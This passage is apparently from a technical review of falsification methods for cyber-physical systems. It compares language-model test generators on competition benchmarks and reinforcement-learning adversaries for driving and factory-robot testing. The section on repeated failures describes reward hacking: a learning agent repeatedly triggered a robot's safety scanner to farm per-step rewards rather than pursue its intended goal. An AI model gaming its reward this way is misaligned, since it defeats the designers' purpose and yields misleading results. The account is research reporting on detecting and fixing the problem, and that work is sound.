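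The critical time also helps with requirements that mix units. In the earlier AT6a example, an ordinary optimiser receives only the robustness value, +400. The language model also receives the critical time, which is when the engine speed peaked, and can infer from it that it has to slow the engine down.

### Results against the 2025 tools

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini at high reasoning effort, with the 2025 competition results in the free input format. They ranked tools by falsification rate, then by mean number of runs. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. To limit API charges, they allowed it only 100 runs per attempt, against 1,500 for the other tools. The lower cap does not distort its mean number of runs on those 14 requirements, because the tool succeeded in all ten attempts on each.

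Some of LLM-Falsifier's leads are too small to establish with ten attempts. On AT6b, it averaged 4.7 runs and FReaK averaged 6.2. On CC5, a requirement on the line of cars, LLM-Falsifier averaged 17.1 runs and random testing averaged 28.5. Its lead is much clearer on CCx, where it averaged 9.0 runs and FReaK averaged 110.5.

The ranking also understates LLM-Falsifier's result on CC4, where it came third because only five of its ten attempts succeeded. The successful attempts averaged 58.6 runs. Counting the runs spent on the failed attempts raises this to about 159 runs per counterexample, slightly fewer than FReaK's 177.

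### What each kind of information adds

The ablation starts with a prompt that contains only numbered inputs and a list of past tests with their robustness. It then adds the signal names and the requirement, then the output signals, and finally the critical time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, at low reasoning effort to save money. The table shows the mean number of runs over successful attempts, with the number of successes in brackets where there were fewer than ten.

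| Requirement | Numbered inputs | + names and requirement | + output signals | + critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AT53: third gear | 7.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| AT6b: slow engine | 60.2 (5) | 50.7 (9) | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| CC3: two distances | 14.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CC4: repeated distance | none | 32.0 (3) | 50.0 (3) | none |
| CC5: linked distances | 12.0 | 59.0 (5) | 49.5 (4) | 29.0 (7) |
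| Magnet: overshoot | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On AT1, almost all the improvement comes from giving the model the input names and the requirement. Once the names identify the throttle and the brake, there is little left to search for. Even with numbered inputs, the model did far better than random testing, which found no violation in 15,000 runs. Part of its advantage therefore comes from searching well, or from a tendency to try extreme values, rather than from knowledge about cars.

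A counterexample to AT6b needs a high vehicle speed with a slow engine, so full throttle does not work. The four prompts needed about 160, 62, 14 and 9 runs per counterexample, including failed attempts. Including the output signals gave the largest improvement, probably because they show vehicle speed and engine speed separately.

The evidence for the critical time is weaker. Adding it reduced the mean from 14.2 to 9.3 on AT6b, but ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish means that close. On CC4 the number of successes fell from three to none. A single step of the ablation adds the names, the requirement and an instruction to reason about them, so it cannot show which of these helped.

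On CC5, giving gpt-5-nano more information made the search worse. With numbered inputs, it found a counterexample in all ten attempts and needed 12 runs per counterexample. With the full prompt, it succeeded seven times and needed 72 runs per counterexample, including the runs from failed attempts. With names and the requirement, it succeeded four times and needed about 159. The drop from ten successes to seven could be chance, but the drop to four is unlikely to be. CC5 combines four time windows with an "if" condition on the distance between the first two cars, and a small model may misread such a formula and then keep following the wrong plan. The problem may be specific to gpt-5-nano, because two other models found counterexamples in all ten attempts with the full prompt, gpt-5-mini in 17.1 runs on average and the open model gpt-oss-20b in 8.9.

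In the three-model comparison, gpt-5-mini usually needed the fewest runs. It found a violation of CCx in every attempt, while gpt-5-nano found one only once and gpt-oss-20b never did. But gpt-5-mini ran at high reasoning effort and the others at low effort, so the comparison does not show whether its better results came from the model or from the longer reasoning.

### First-run successes and extreme inputs

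LLM-Falsifier found violations of six requirements on the first run of every attempt: AT1, AT2, CC1, CC2, the magnet's overshoot requirement, and the F-16's requirement not to hit the ground. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues argue that this would be nearly impossible for a purely numerical optimiser, which has no information before its first test. But a program can start with an extreme input without any information, and their table also shows that FReaK found a violation of the F-16 requirement on the first run in all ten attempts.

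Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues (2022) proposed a suitable baseline in *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method*. It alternates between random tests and "corners", where every setting is at its minimum or maximum, and it found a violation of CC2 in the fixed format in a single run. All the hints that ATheNA's engineers wrote for the six requirements also push inputs towards the ends of their ranges. The F-16 may be harder, since neither corners nor random tests violated its requirement in the 2019 version of the benchmark.

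How well testing corners works depends on how the program describes the inputs. The transmission's ten settings have 1,024 corners. To violate AT1, the first four throttle settings must be at maximum and the first two brake settings at zero. One corner in 64 meets these conditions, so trying the corners in random order would take about 60 runs on average, more than gpt-5-nano needed with numbered inputs. If each signal instead stays at one end of its range for the whole run, only four tests remain, and one of them is full throttle with no braking. This baseline would therefore violate AT1 in at most four runs, without using any information about what the signals mean.

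Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Input Pulse Generators* (2021). Their inputs were square waves that switched between the two ends of the input range, and the program varied only the period. A very long period gives a constant input. Using corner and random values for the period, the program found violations of AT1, CC1 and CC3 in an average of 5 runs each and of CC2 in one. It succeeded in all 20 attempts on each requirement.

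The overshoot requirement is the best evidence that an extreme first guess can look like knowledge. The language models' first test violated it in all 60 attempts, including the ten where the prompt named no signals and left out the requirement. In the fixed format, the reference stays constant for more than 13 seconds and the requirement covers only the first three seconds, so a single number between 1.95 and 2.05 decides the outcome. Random testing needs about 832 runs per counterexample, which means that only about 0.12% of this range leads to a violation. If that 0.12% lies at one end of the range, an extreme value always falls within it.

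This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Ramezani and colleagues let the reference vary from 1 to 3, so their experiments do not cover the overshoot requirement. A difference in the test setup could also produce a perfect score, as happened with ARIsTEO. Two runs, one with the reference held at its minimum and one at its maximum, would show whether extreme values are enough.

### Where random testing does better

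On the magnet's 3% settling requirement, gpt-5-mini found a counterexample in one of ten attempts, on run 97. Including the nine failures, it used 997 runs to find one counterexample, while random testing in the same format averages 38.6. A random tester with that average would find one within 100 runs in about 93% of attempts, so the model's lower cap of 100 runs per attempt does not explain the difference.

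LLM-Falsifier also failed in every attempt on AT51 and AT54, the first-gear and fourth-gear requirements, where plateaus in robustness give the language model no direction. The names help less here too, because they don't indicate the speed and throttle at which this particular car changes gear. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest adding the gear-change rules to the prompt.

The steam condenser benchmark shows another gap in language models' knowledge. A neural network controls the condenser, and the pressure has to stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a run. None of the three language models found a violation. Ramezani and colleagues noticed that a known counterexample switched back and forth between the ends of the input range, and suspected resonance, in which inputs at the right frequency build up a large response. A language model can't infer that frequency from the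 word "pressure". The researchers varied the period of their square wave and needed 221 runs on average to find a violation, or 81 with a numerical optimiser.

Square waves also violated AT51 in an average of 23 runs, AT54 in 17, and two magnet requirements in 9 and 10. Some of the magnet's pulses may have switched sooner than the competition's three-second minimum gap allows. The transmission results do not have this problem, and they suggest that choosing better input signals can help where knowing the signal names does not.

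### GLLMPro in the 2026 competition

GLLMPro, which entered the competition in 2026, also uses a language model to generate tests. Khandait and colleagues write that the prompt contains the requirement, the signal names and the robustness of earlier tests, but they do not mention output signals or a critical time. The model, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, proposes up to eight tests at once. A separate check discards any that are malformed, repeated or outside the permitted range, and the discarded tests do not count as runs.

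GLLMPro used the fixed format and LLM-Falsifier used the free one, so the table compares each with random testing in its own format. Brackets again show the number of successes if there were fewer than ten.

| Requirement | Random, free | LLM-Falsifier, free | Random, fixed | GLLMPro, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed limit | none | 1.0 | none | 1.0 |
| AT51: first gear | 923.0 (1) | none | 20.5 | 36.4 |
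| AT54: fourth gear | 932.0 (3) | none | 47.9 | 161.0 |
| AT6a: slow engine, 4 s | 74.4 | 3.3 | 156.6 | 30.7 |
| AT6b: slow engine, 8 s | 251.3 | 4.7 | 472.2 | 316.7 (9) |
| CC3: two distances | 77.9 | 1.7 | 19.6 | 3.7 |
| CC5: linked distances | 28.5 | 17.1 | 37.4 | 250.9 (7) |
| Magnet: 3% settling | 38.6 | 97.0 (1) | 277.2 | 158.2 |

On AT6b, GLLMPro needed about 483 runs per counterexample, counting its failed attempt, which is no better than random testing. This agrees with the ablation, where names and the requirement were not enough on AT6b and the output signals made the largest difference. The missing output signals are only the most likely explanation, because the input format, the model and the batches of eight also differ.

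GLLMPro did even worse on CC5 than gpt-5-nano. Including its three failures, it needed about 894 runs per counterexample, 24 times as many as random testing. Two language models have done badly on this requirement when given its formula and signal names, so bad luck is a less likely explanation.

The pacemaker benchmark shows how much names can help a language model when the physics is simple. The device has to pace the heart between 8 and 15 times in ten seconds, and the input is the minimum heart rate, from 50 to 90 beats per minute. The lowest setting is the obvious place to start, because 50 beats per minute is only 8.3 beats in ten seconds. GLLMPro averaged 4.8 runs, while random testing succeeded in six of ten attempts and needed about 1,576 runs per counterexample.

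### Whether the models had seen the benchmarks

The competition has published its models and reports for years, so the language models' training data may include these benchmarks. The 2019 report described an attack on AT1 that starts from extreme inputs. If a language model is reproducing such a result from its training data, its simulation count leaves out the work people did to find it, and the model may do much worse on a company's private simulator. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not test for this.

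The models could have solved AT1 without remembering a solution. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-20b worked out from the requirement that the input needed high throttle and low brake. OpenAI does not provide the full reasoning of gpt-5-mini, so nobody can check whether it did the same. The models failed on AT51, AT54 and the steam condenser even though Ramezani and colleagues had published a successful method for all three in 2021, which also suggests that the models did not simply recall solutions.

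The ablation cannot show whether the model reasons about the benchmark or recalls it, because the signal names would help with both. A better test would keep the names but change the system, for example by giving the car a new engine, different gear-change points and a new speed limit. The model should still do well if it applies general knowledge of cars, but do worse if it reproduces published inputs.

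The competition's five synthetic systems provide a second test. A program generated them, and their outputs have names such as b1 and b2, so knowledge of physics does not help. The 2026 results do not include GLLMPro's performance on these systems.

### When fewer runs save time

With gpt-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier needs 4.7 iterations for AT6b, which take about 384 seconds at 81.8 seconds each. Random testing needs 251.3 runs, so LLM-Falsifier is faster only if a simulation takes longer than about 1.5 seconds. The weaker models need more runs but answer faster, which lowers the threshold to about 0.4 seconds for gpt-5-nano and about 0.3 seconds for gpt-oss-20b.

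Random testing is a weak baseline on AT1, because trying the four constant extremes in random order would take only 2.5 runs on average. A single guess from gpt-5-mini saves 1.5 of those runs but takes 82 seconds, so it saves time overall only if a simulation takes about 55 seconds or more.

The choice between language models also depends on the simulator's speed. On AT6b, gpt-5-mini needs 4.6 fewer runs than gpt-5-nano but takes almost five minutes longer to propose its tests, so it is faster overall only when a simulation takes more than about a minute. On a simulator as slow as the satellite model, which takes 84 minutes per run, 4.6 fewer runs would save more than six hours.

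## Learned driving adversaries compared on coverage, realism and time

A learned adversary is an agent that controls another road user and tries to make the system under test fail. Studies of these adversaries address how many kinds of failure a search misses and whether a real driver would ever behave like the road users in the tests. Low simulation counts, like some of those for the language models, don't show either.

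In a direct comparison from 2026, a learned adversary found more violations per run than a sampling method on one of two roads, but fewer per hour on both. Its violations covered more of the possible failures on one road, but the evidence that they were more realistic is too weak to rely on.

### Checking a learner against an exact answer

For a simple enough system, reachability analysis can reveal failures that a search has missed, because it calculates every starting state from which some permitted disturbance leads to failure. These states make up the backward reachable set. In an example from *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an aircraft inside another's backward reachable set could collide with it unless the two are properly controlled.

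The calculation starts at the failure and works backwards. Suppose a host car follows a lead car at a gap of g metres and is closing in at w metres per second. Each second,

g becomes g − w, and w becomes 0.5w + b.

The controller halves the closing speed w, and the lead's braking adds b, which is between 0 and 2. A collision occurs when the gap g ≤ 0, so there is a collision within one second if g ≤ w. To find the states that can lead to a collision within two seconds, we replace g and w in this inequality with their next values, using the worst braking, b = 2. Repeating this step gives the states that can lead to a collision within three seconds.

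| Collision possible within | Starting states |
|---|---|
| 1 second | g ≤ w |
| 2 seconds | g ≤ 1.5w + 2 |
| 3 seconds | g ≤ 1.75w + 5 |

A host 10 m behind the lead and closing at 4 m/s is safe for two seconds, which requires a gap of 1.5 × 4 + 2 = 8 m, but not for three, which requires 1.75 × 4 + 5 = 12 m. Running the equations forwards confirms this, where full braking takes the gap from 10 m to 6, 2 and −2 m after one, two and three seconds. The table also identifies the safe states, which simulation could do only by trying every disturbance.

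In *Reinforcement Learning as an Alternative to Reachability Analysis for Falsification*, Johansson, Molina Acosta and colleagues (2021) applied both methods to a linear cruise controller simple enough for an exact answer. They trained the learner with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that RIGAA uses, and chose a reward that made the learner's value function, its estimate of future reward from each state, directly comparable with the exact set. For example, if a crash earns 1, everything else earns 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, a state three steps from an unavoidable crash has a value of 0.9³, or 0.73. A state from which no crash is possible has a value of 0.

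The team reports good agreement between the learner and reachability analysis. Johansson (2021), whose thesis *Machine Learning Based Methods for Virtual Validation of Autonomous Driving* includes this study, calls the match fair and recommends the learner only where some approximation error is acceptable. The learner handled a larger region of states and disturbances than reachability analysis, but it needed many simulator runs even for this small system.

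Agreement with the exact answer is a poor measure of a tester. If 5% of starting states can end in failure, a learner that calls every state safe agrees 95% of the time. The share of dangerous states from which the learner causes a violation is a more useful measure. A false alarm does less harm than a missed danger, because one simulation exposes it.

Exact answers soon become impractical to compute as the number of variables grows. A common form of reachability analysis divides the state space into a grid. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points and six give a trillion. The methods for linear systems do not need a grid, but Johansson notes that the computation required for reachability analysis still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Reachability analysis also works poorly with saturation, such as when brakes reach their limit. Elimelech, Lahijanian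 and colleagues (2024) add in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that reachability analysis, like model-based falsification, requires knowledge of the system's dynamics.

When Johansson and colleagues moved from cruise control to steering, reachability analysis produced no solution in a reasonable time, while the learner found violations. The result is preliminary, and without an exact answer nobody can tell how many dangerous states the learner missed. The learner's good agreement on cruise control is only indirect evidence about steering.

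Newer methods use reinforcement learning to approximate reachability values. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, whereas reachability depends on the worst moment of a run. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) gives a learning rule whose exact solution is a reachability value, so training needs no hand-designed reward. Because the learned result can still be wrong, *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) adds a check after training that can guarantee parts of the learned set. Its examples include a racing drone with 12 state variables and a simulated highway manoeuvre with 10, far too many for a fine grid.

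### Violations per run and per hour

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) compared a learned adversary with a sampling method on two simulated roads in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*. On one, a platoon of cars follows the adversary in a single lane. The other has multiple lanes, and the adversary can also attack by steering. The cars under test use adaptive cruise control with a lane-changing program. The adversary succeeds if two of these cars come too close to each other while it keeps a safe distance from them, so ramming them does not count as success.

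The learner uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that is similar to DDPG but also rewards varied actions. At each step the learner receives 346 numbers, mostly from simulated laser scanners, and outputs an acceleration and a steering angle.

Cross-entropy sampling starts from a manoeuvre an engineer has written, with adjustable settings such as when and how hard to brake. It draws many random settings, keeps those that come closest to a violation, and draws the next settings from a distribution fitted to them. Because it changes only these settings, it cannot produce a different type of manoeuvre.

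Each method made 1,000 runs, and the team repeated the experiment four times. The hourly rates below follow from the reported seconds per simulation.

| Average result | Platoon: sampling | Platoon: learner | Multi-lane: sampling | Multi-lane: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in 1,000 runs | 528 | 104 | 118 | 155 |
| Seconds per run | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Violations per hour | 528 | 51 | 193 | 77 |
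| Discrepancy (lower is better) | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| Dispersion (lower is better) | 0.954 | 0.903 | 0.852 | 0.830 |
| Divergence from ordinary driving | 1.067 | 0.883 | 0.087 | 0.009 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the learner is more sample efficient on the multi-lane road, where it needs about 6.5 runs per violation, compared with 8.5 for sampling. But each of the learner's runs takes more than three times as long, so sampling finds two and a half times as many violations per hour. In the platoon, sampling is ten times as fast.

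A slower simulator could reverse the result on the multi-lane road. If the learner's extra five seconds per run are a fixed amount of computation, the learner becomes faster than sampling once a simulation takes more than about 16 seconds. If they come from longer simulated drives, the extra time would grow as the simulator slows, and the learner might never become faster. A slower simulator would not help the learner in the platoon, where it finds fewer violations per run than sampling does.

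The paper does not state whether the counts or times include training. Uncounted training time could only lower the learner's hourly rate, so sampling has the higher rate either way. But uncounted training runs could erase the learner's lead in simulation count. On the multi-lane road, 315 of them would be enough to do so for a single batch of 1,000.

The sampling figures also leave out the time an engineer spends writing the manoeuvre. In the platoon, the learner took about two hours to find its 104 violations, and sampling would find as many in 12 minutes. If the learner's two hours include training, it would finish first whenever writing the manoeuvre took more than about 1 hour and 50 minutes. On the multi-lane road, that threshold is only about 70 minutes. A team that reuses the manoeuvre would soon recover the time spent writing it.

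The experiment has no random baseline, so it does not show how much either method gains from its search. Running the written manoeuvre with random settings would show how much the engineer's knowledge contributes to the 528 violations. An untrained agent with the same controls would provide the equivalent baseline for the learner.

### Measuring coverage

Chang and colleagues describe each violation by a few features and measure how well the violations fill the space of possible feature values. For the platoon, the features are which cars crashed, time until the collision, the share of hard accelerations and the average distance between cars. The multi-lane features include hard steering and speed at impact, so the scores cannot be compared between roads.

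Discrepancy measures how unevenly the violations fill the space. It compares each region's share of the violations with its share of the space and, in its simplest form, takes the largest difference. Dispersion measures the biggest gap, as the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest violation.

Suppose one feature runs from 0 to 1 and a search finds four violations, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Dispersion and discrepancy are both 0.125, the lowest possible for four points. If the search then finds 96 more violations at 0.125, dispersion stays the same because the gaps have not changed. Discrepancy rises to 0.845 because 97% of the violations now lie in the first 12.5% of the range. A search that keeps rediscovering one failure therefore has a worse discrepancy, even if it has also found rare ones.

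In the platoon, the learner did better than sampling on both discrepancy and dispersion, with only a fifth as many violations. This is good evidence that sampling's 528 violations included many variations on the same manoeuvre. On the multi-lane road, the learner's discrepancy was clearly worse. Its dispersion was slightly better, but with four repetitions the difference could be chance.

Both methods left large gaps. If each of the four platoon features runs from 0 to 1, the centre of the space is 1 away from every corner, so a dispersion above 0.9 is high. But some of the empty space may represent crashes that cannot happen. For example, a car that never accelerates hard may be unable to cause a collision in the first second. Dispersion does not distinguish impossible failures from missed ones, so an exact reachable set, where one is available, is a better test of coverage.

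### Measuring realism

A violation is more useful to an engineer if another driver might plausibly cause it. Chang and colleagues measured realism by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's behaviour and that of a driver who is not trying to cause a crash. For two sets of probabilities p and q, it is

D = Σ p ln(p/q),

which is zero when they are identical. If the adversary brakes hard 20% of the time and an ordinary driver does so 5% of the time, D is 0.2 ln 4 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.95), or about 0.14. The study's features include hard acceleration, time spent outside the lane and how close the adversary came to the other cars.

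The learner's average divergence was lower on both roads, and the paper lists more realistic counterexamples among its contributions, but the differences are too small relative to the variation to establish this. In the platoon, the averages differ by 0.18, with standard deviations of 0.77 and 0.61 over the four repetitions. On the multi-lane road, they differ by 0.08, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.17.

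The spread printed for the learner's multi-lane figure is also oddly large. A true divergence cannot be negative, and four non-negative numbers that average 0.009 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.018. Either some of the estimates were negative, which can happen when the data are limited, or the printed spread describes something other than the four repetitions.

Even an accurate divergence would miss an important kind of unrealistic behaviour. An adversary that brakes hard no more often than other drivers, but always at the worst possible moment, would score as ordinary on that feature. A stricter measure would be how likely an ordinary driver is to take the same action in the same situation.

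### Repeated failures and exploited rewards

The concern that a learner will keep finding the same failure has also come up outside driving. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues tested a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023). The learner controlled a simulated worker's walking speed and direction and tried to cause a collision. Collisions did not count if the worker walked into a stationary robot or into the back of a moving one.

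The robot's controller predicts where the worker will go. As a backup, a laser scanner stops the robot if anyone enters a zone around it. The team tried three starting positions and three scanner settings: none, a 1.25 m radius and a 2 m radius. Each search had 20,000 runs of up to 30 seconds. The random baseline included a rule that kept the worker from walking into walls, because random testing wasted many runs without it.

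The better of two learners caused more collisions than random testing in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the other did so in 19. To measure variety, Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into nine types by direction, speed and whether the scanner had triggered, or eight types without a scanner. Summed over the nine set-ups, there were 78 possible types, of which the better learner found 62, the other 61 and random testing 59. The learners kept returning to similar collisions but still found about as many types as random testing. Because they caused more collisions of each type, a shorter search would also be less likely to miss a type.

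The reward caused a more serious problem. The weaker learner received a reward at every step. A collision earned 100 to 200 points, depending on the speeds. Any other step earned e⁻ᵈ if the robot was moving, where d was its distance from the worker in metres, and nothing if it was standing still. The learner learned to make the worker step in front of the robot, trigger the scanner, step away so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out.

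A rough calculation shows how the learner could earn more by avoiding a collision than by causing a mild one. Suppose the simulator takes 20 steps a second and the worker spends half of a 30-second run 1 m from the moving robot. Without discounting, those 300 steps earn 0.37 points each, or about 110 in total. The mildest collision earns 100 and ends the run. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want.

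Huck and colleagues first ended any run in which the worker stayed in the scanner zone for a long time without a collision, which reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. They then gave the learner one reward at the end of each run, based on the run's most dangerous moment. Repeating a near miss no longer increased the reward, and the team saw no more reward hacking. The change also cut the average time per search from about 57 hours to 34. The learner with this reward is the one that did better on collisions and variety.

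Basing the reward on the worst moment makes it resemble robustness, but it also delays feedback, which CRLFal's step-by-step reward is meant to avoid. In the robot study, removing the incentive to collect small rewards evidently mattered more than this delay. Huck and colleagues suggest that future versions could also reward collisions for differing from earlier ones.

Chang and colleagues' reward has a similar weakness. At every step before the end, it credits the adversary for moving forward and driving fast, which the adversary can do without endangering anyone. This may partly explain the learner's low count in the platoon. Running the same agent with only the final reward would test this explanation.

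### Reusing a trained adversary

The time spent training an adversary is easier to justify if the adversary remains useful after the system changes. A fixed counterexample often stops working after such a change. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) give the example of a pursuer that traps a fleeing agent in the corner of a grid by moving three cells up and two to the left. If the agent starts in a different cell, or moves two cells at a time, the same five moves will probably fail. A trained policy chooses each move from the current positions, so it can still pursue the agent.

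The later version, *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023), gives conditions under which a violation carries over. For a changed system, the condition compares the size of the violation with how much the change can alter the system's behaviour. Suppose the adversary brings two cars 0.5 m closer than the requirement allows. If an update never changes the relevant distances by more than 0.3 m when the adversary takes the same actions, the cars still come at least 0.2 m too close. The 0.3 m limit is hard to know in advance, especially for software without usable equations.

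For a new starting state, the condition uses the learned value function. If the original violation has a margin of τ, the new one has a margin of at least

τ − (2α + β)/γᵀ.

Here β is the largest permitted difference between the two states' learned values, α is the largest error in those values, T is the number of steps, and γ is the discount factor. The guarantee is useful only when this expression is above zero.

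Qin and colleagues checked the formula on a cruise controller in the driving simulator CARLA, with a frozen adversary that no longer learned.

| Permitted difference in value, β | Guaranteed margin | New starting states | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 1,225 | 97.3% |
| 0.2 | −0.089 | 1,633 | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | −0.455 | 1,883 | 83.1% |
| 1 | −1.067 | 3,159 | 49.5% |
| 2 | −2.289 | 3,571 | 43.8% |

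In the first row, the guaranteed margin is positive, so every start should have led to a violation, but 33 did not. At least one assumption must have failed, most likely the assumed accuracy of the learned values. Qin and colleagues note that the average margin stayed above the bound in every row, but the theorem applies to each start, not just the average.

The value function was still a good guide to which starts led to violations. The last four rows each show 1,565 violations, so raising β from 0.2 to 2 added 1,938 starts but no violations. A tester could use such a boundary to choose new starting states, much as in reachability analysis, but only after checking it with simulations.

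The evidence for changed systems is more limited because it comes only from the grid, and none of the changes tested there resembles a typical software update to a car. An adversary trained on a 4 × 4 grid against an agent that moves two cells at a time caught it from 68% of starting positions. It caught agents that move one, three or four cells from 68–73% of starting positions, while a random pursuer did so from 3–7%. On a 10 × 10 grid, the trained adversary's success rate fell to 9%.

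Reusing a trained adversary on new software versions saves more time when random testing rarely finds a violation. In CARLA, Qin and colleagues trained an adversary to cut in front of another car. After 106 runs and 2.5 hours, 71% of runs ended in a collision. At that rate, the adversary would need about 1.4 runs on average to cause a collision with a new, equally vulnerable version of the car's software. If random testing needs 20 runs, the adversary makes up for its 106 training runs by the sixth version. If random testing needs only two, this takes about 180 versions. The study doesn't report how random testing performs in the driving scenarios. But if the 71% covers all 106 training runs, even a barely trained adversary caused many collisions, so random testing may need closer to two runs than 20.

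Qin and colleagues propose running trained adversaries as quick checks before developers merge a change into the main software. A violation shows that the new version can still fail, but a pass is harder to interpret. An adversary trained on one weakness may find nothing once developers have repaired it, even if the repair has introduced a fault elsewhere. The team would then have to spend time retraining the adversary on the new version.
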